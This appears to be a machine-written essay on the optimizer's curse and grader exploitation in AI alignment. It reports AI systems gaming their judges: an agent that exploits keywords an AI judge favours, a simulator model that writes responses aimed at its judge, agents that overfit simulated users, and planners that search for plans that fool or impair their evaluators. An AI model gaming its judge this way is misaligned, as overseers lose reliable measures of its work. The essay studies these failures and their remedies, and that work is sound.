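Choosing the highest score favours errors even when nobody looks for them on purpose, the way the second child does with his mother. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, give an example with three projects, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates their values with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so anyone who picks that project should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 1,000 such projects the expected shortfall is about 3.2, and with a million it is about 4.9.

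Real projects differ in value, so a high score usually reflects some real value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much of the winner's lead is real when AI systems try out changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. If half of the variation in scores comes from real differences, and the winning change scores 10 points above the average, its expected true lead is 5 points.

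The same thing can happen with a single proposal if the system accepts it only when it tests well. If a change makes a system 1 point worse and the test has a typical error of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, its test score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about such projects, which pulls very high estimates back towards the usual range. This gives a more realistic estimate of the winner's value. But if the projects are similar and every estimate is equally uncertain, all the estimates shrink in the same proportion and the same project wins. The choice changes only if the judge knows which estimates are less reliable, and a wide enough search will also find cases where the judge is wrong about an estimate's reliability.

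With random errors like these, the curse grows slowly as the number of options increases. Going from three options to a million makes the disappointment less than six times as large. The disappointment could be much larger if the human model has a few very large errors, especially if the planner can find them.

Turner agrees that the curse comes in degrees. A researcher choosing among three projects might be grumpy while considering the best one and pick another, but that mistake is unlikely to ruin the researcher. Turner also expects reflective agents, which think about how they plan, to keep the curse small. Someone who wants a sound bridge wouldn't pay a consultant to write the most convincing plan, because they would expect a worse bridge. They avoid inputs likely to fool them for the same reason the first child avoids talk of video games. An agent that wants only the rating has the opposite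 incentive, because any error that raises the rating helps it.

### How far people avoid what would fool them

Wei Dai doubted that this avoidance works as well as Turner suggested. Dai reasoned that a person who considers more plans, and stranger ones, is more likely to find an excellent plan but also to find one that fools them. People consider few plans compared with a computer, yet they often fall for scams and cults. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win followers. Dai thought that many crazy ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but still thought it a mistake to build a system that tries to find them.

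Dai thought competition made the problem worse. To be as capable as a human society, an AI system might have to search through as many ideas as the whole society does, and so encounter dangerous ones at least as often. A system that limited its search might also lose to a rival that searched all plans for the highest-scoring one. Turner thought the rival would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to spend effort both finding tricks that fool its judgment and defending against them.

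Avoidance can also fail when nobody is hostile and the agent has good values. In an example from a commenter called tailcalled, the first child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would help him concentrate, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner accepted that this could happen. The child doesn't want to make such mistakes, but that only helps if he notices this one before the operation.

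Steven Byrnes questioned whether people make decisions without a grader. He thinks the human brain chooses plans more or less by scoring them, and that people experience the score as a feeling that something is a good idea. Most people act on this feeling while thinking about the world, whereas a hedonist thinks about the feeling itself and looks for whatever will produce more of it. Turner agreed with the distinction and said he had not been arguing against scores in general. A system can therefore contain a grader without making high grades its goal.

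Byrnes also argued that giving an AI system values of its own only hides the conflict. If a programmer tries to make a system want diamonds, it will want diamonds as it understands them. A method that the system considers a brilliant new way of making diamonds may look like a loophole to the programmer.

Rohin Shah made a similar point about the two children, arguing that Turner had described how one design could fail without asking how the other could. The mother might intend to produce the first child but get one who values doing difficult things that require hard work. He would sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Someone training a system to value diamonds might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the system for it, so that it came to value pictures.

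Turner replied that values can be good enough without being exactly right. Many people love their mothers, though no two love them in exactly the same way. But one badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches all plans for the highest rating. Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the system can't find an error to exploit.

Paul Christiano asked what designers should do instead. They could avoid building systems that search for high-scoring plans, but this works only if planning turns out not to be very useful or everyone can be persuaded to give it up. Otherwise, someone has to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning, and systems that learn to plan on their own may raise similar difficulties. Turner said he did not object to planning, only to making the grader's score its purpose.

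Turner's argument is convincing as a warning about incentives. A system optimized for high ratings will keep searching for ways to fool the judge, however good the judge becomes. But Shah seems right that this doesn't make it easier to instil good values directly. A human model that chooses actions avoids the incentive to fool a judge, but it foresees trouble only as well as the person does, so it would probably avoid heroin but perhaps not cigarettes.

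### Designs that reward a system for fooling its judge

Many alignment proposals use one AI system to help train or check another. FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, compared several of these proposals in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It used its own judgment to rate the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Design | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
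|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a model's predictions of human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Training with AI help for the judge, as in debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that inspect or test the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two designs reward the main system for any error in its favour, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Imitation rewards it for doing what people did, so the nearest equivalent to cheating is copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. But an imitator performs only at about the human level.

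Iterated amplification is meant to extend what a model imitating a person can do by letting it put questions to copies of itself. The imitator has a reason to avoid questions likely to mislead its copies, much as a person avoids situations that cloud their judgment. But it also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses, which the copies share, and one corrupted answer could corrupt every answer that depends on it.

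A system gains little by fooling an inspection tool that plays no part in its training. But if developers adjust the training after each failed inspection and try again, the system that finally passes may do so because it has the kind of fault the tool misses.

FAR AI also suggests periodically resetting the main system to an earlier version and continuing its training with the latest judge. The judge then has to learn not to fall for the same trick repeatedly, rather than resist every trick the first time. Resets help the judge because they erase what the main system learned about fooling it, but not what the judge learned from those attempts.

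### Using a model to rule actions out

A human model could also reject unacceptable actions and leave the choice among the rest to something else. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests why this might tolerate more error in the model. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognising cats, but trying to create the most cat-like picture may exploit the errors in that idea.

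Carlsmith thinks moral rules are more like the first task. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses what to say for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. An AI system might have learned a concept Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The system could still refuse to lie whenever it mattered, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy.

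Such a rule also gives an agent less reason to seek power. Someone who simply refuses to lie will refuse now, even if this means they will tell five lies later, whereas someone trying to minimise the number of lies in the world might want to control everyone who could tell one.

Carlsmith doesn't think rules alone make AI systems safe. A system that pursues a distant goal but can't lie may look for ways to mislead people without technically lying. The rule might also be too weak to hold when the stakes are high. But if it is absolute, the system might become obsessed with tiny risks of breaking it. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

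The comparison with photographs is most reassuring when nobody chose the photographs to confuse the classifier. If a planner generates thousands of plans and uses a human model to filter them, it may be selecting for the model's mistakes. The filter is therefore safer when the planner proposes a few options and has no information about what will pass.

### Letting the judge refuse, and giving it help

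Turner and Dai disagreed about an extreme case in which a group of enhanced people spend 5,000 years evaluating a single plan. Turner expected that some plan would impair the evaluators' thinking so that they stopped early and returned an enormous score. Dai would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving the evaluators and their AI helpers without looking at the plan. If the evaluators still weren't sure they could judge the plan safely, they would return an error.

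This gives the judge some of the freedom a person has. It works only if the judge can recognise danger before the plan affects it, and the system treats an error as a rejection. Turner replied that the whole procedure, including the decision to refuse, would still have to be secure against every plan. A very strict rule can achieve this. For example, a grader could score one exact way of sitting in a chair and chewing gum as 1, and everything else as 0. Such a grader is hard to fool, but it's useful only if the designers already know which plan they want.

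A judge can refuse a plan more easily if it is told where the plan came from. Designers could tell it how many plans the search tried and whether the planner had information about how the judge works. Shah would also give the judge the reasoning behind each plan. For example, the planner's reasoning might reveal the purpose of making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, which the proposal alone doesn't.

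Turner didn't think a smarter judge would solve the problem. Checking a plan may be no easier than making one when the planner knows how the judge works and designs the plan to fool it. FAR AI's experiments with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, showed that extra thinking can correct some errors but barely reduce others. One attack won 99% of games when KataGo did no search, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions before each move. Another attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million.

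Better instructions may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers tried to correct an AI judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions six times and comparing its verdicts with expert ratings of 54 software projects, but this approach failed. The paper also describes an AI agent that improved itself using scores from an AI judge. The agent ended up using keywords the judge was sensitive to, though nobody had told it about them, because this was an easier way to score well than doing precise work.

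A second model that looks for cheating did better in *OdysSim* (2026), which describes training a model to simulate people. The model had learned to write responses aimed at the AI judge that scored it. When the developers added a detector that penalised this, the rate of detected cheating fell from 20–25% to almost zero, though that figure excludes any cheating the detector couldn't recognise. The model also learned to give short, generic answers with little in them to check, because the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the developers had to change the scoring.

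As with appetite and reasoning, several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a system that averages the scores of J judges. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

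If the judges' errors are unrelated, averaging ten judges cuts the error variance to a tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges cuts it only to 55%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. Comparing the judges with one another also can't reveal the errors they all share. If they all overrate flattery by 2 points, for example, that error causes no disagreement among them. Finding it takes outside evidence or further assumptions.

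Variety also matters when a human model simulates a user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes AI agents trained to carry out tasks for a simulated user. One agent kept scoring well with the simulator it had trained on, but its performance with a different simulator rose and then fell as training continued. It had learned the first simulator's quirks rather than getting better at the task. Using more varied simulated users reduced the problem.

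### Asking an idealised person for a plan

Designers could replace the ordinary judge with a wiser and better-informed version of a person or a whole society. Such an adviser is difficult to define, and designers would also have to decide what to ask it. Turner thinks a system that looks for the plan an idealised humanity would rate highest is still trying to fool a grader. He considers it safer to work out what program wise and well-meaning designers would recommend, run it, and do nothing else. The idealised people would then make their own proposal instead of being shown millions of plans.

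Dai replied that the judges could get the same result. They could decide on the best program themselves, then give a score of 1 to the plan that runs exactly that program and 0 to every other plan. They would only need to compare the texts, so no clever plan could mislead them. Turner thought this was a good point if comparing the texts was enough. But the judges might have to understand a plan to be sure that it ran their program, and then the plan could fool them.

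Dai's version is safe because the judges decide before they see any of the plans. But both versions assume that the system can predict what idealised people would recommend, and that the recommendation would be good.

### Searching less and distrusting unusual scores

A system could stop at the first plan that scores above some threshold. This avoids searching for the highest score, but it relies on most plans above the threshold being good. Turner suspects that many plans that pass a high threshold will be dangerous.

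Another method, called quantilising, starts from plans that people might ordinarily propose and picks at random from the best-rated fraction of them. Suppose one in a million ordinary proposals would be disastrous, and the system picks from the top 1%. Even if the grader wrongly puts every disastrous proposal in that group, the chance of picking one is one in 10,000. This guarantee holds however bad the grader is, but only if ordinary proposals are mostly safe. The method also limits how good the result can be. Turner asks whether any starting set of plans is safe and also contains enough plans that achieve something difficult.

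A system can also search widely but give less weight to scores for unusual options. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. A second model, called a reward model, scored them, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so the system can use it as a penalty. The table shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

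| How the system chose | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Without the penalty, searching through more answers eventually made the results worse, and far worse on the mixed reasoning questions. The penalty prevented most of the loss in school maths and about half of it in mixed reasoning. The small network had learned only from school maths, but it also helped somewhat with unfamiliar questions. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the score and chose the most typical answer.

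This remedy assumes that unusual options are the ones the grader misjudges, and that the best option is not very unusual. Both assumptions are reasonable for school maths, where a correct solution usually looks much like other correct solutions, but less reasonable for a new way of curing a disease or governing a country.

The penalty also works only on errors that the model makes where it has little training data. People like flattery, and the ratings used to train the model will include many flattering answers. The model can therefore predict with justified confidence that a person will approve of a flattering answer, so the penalty will barely change that answer's score.
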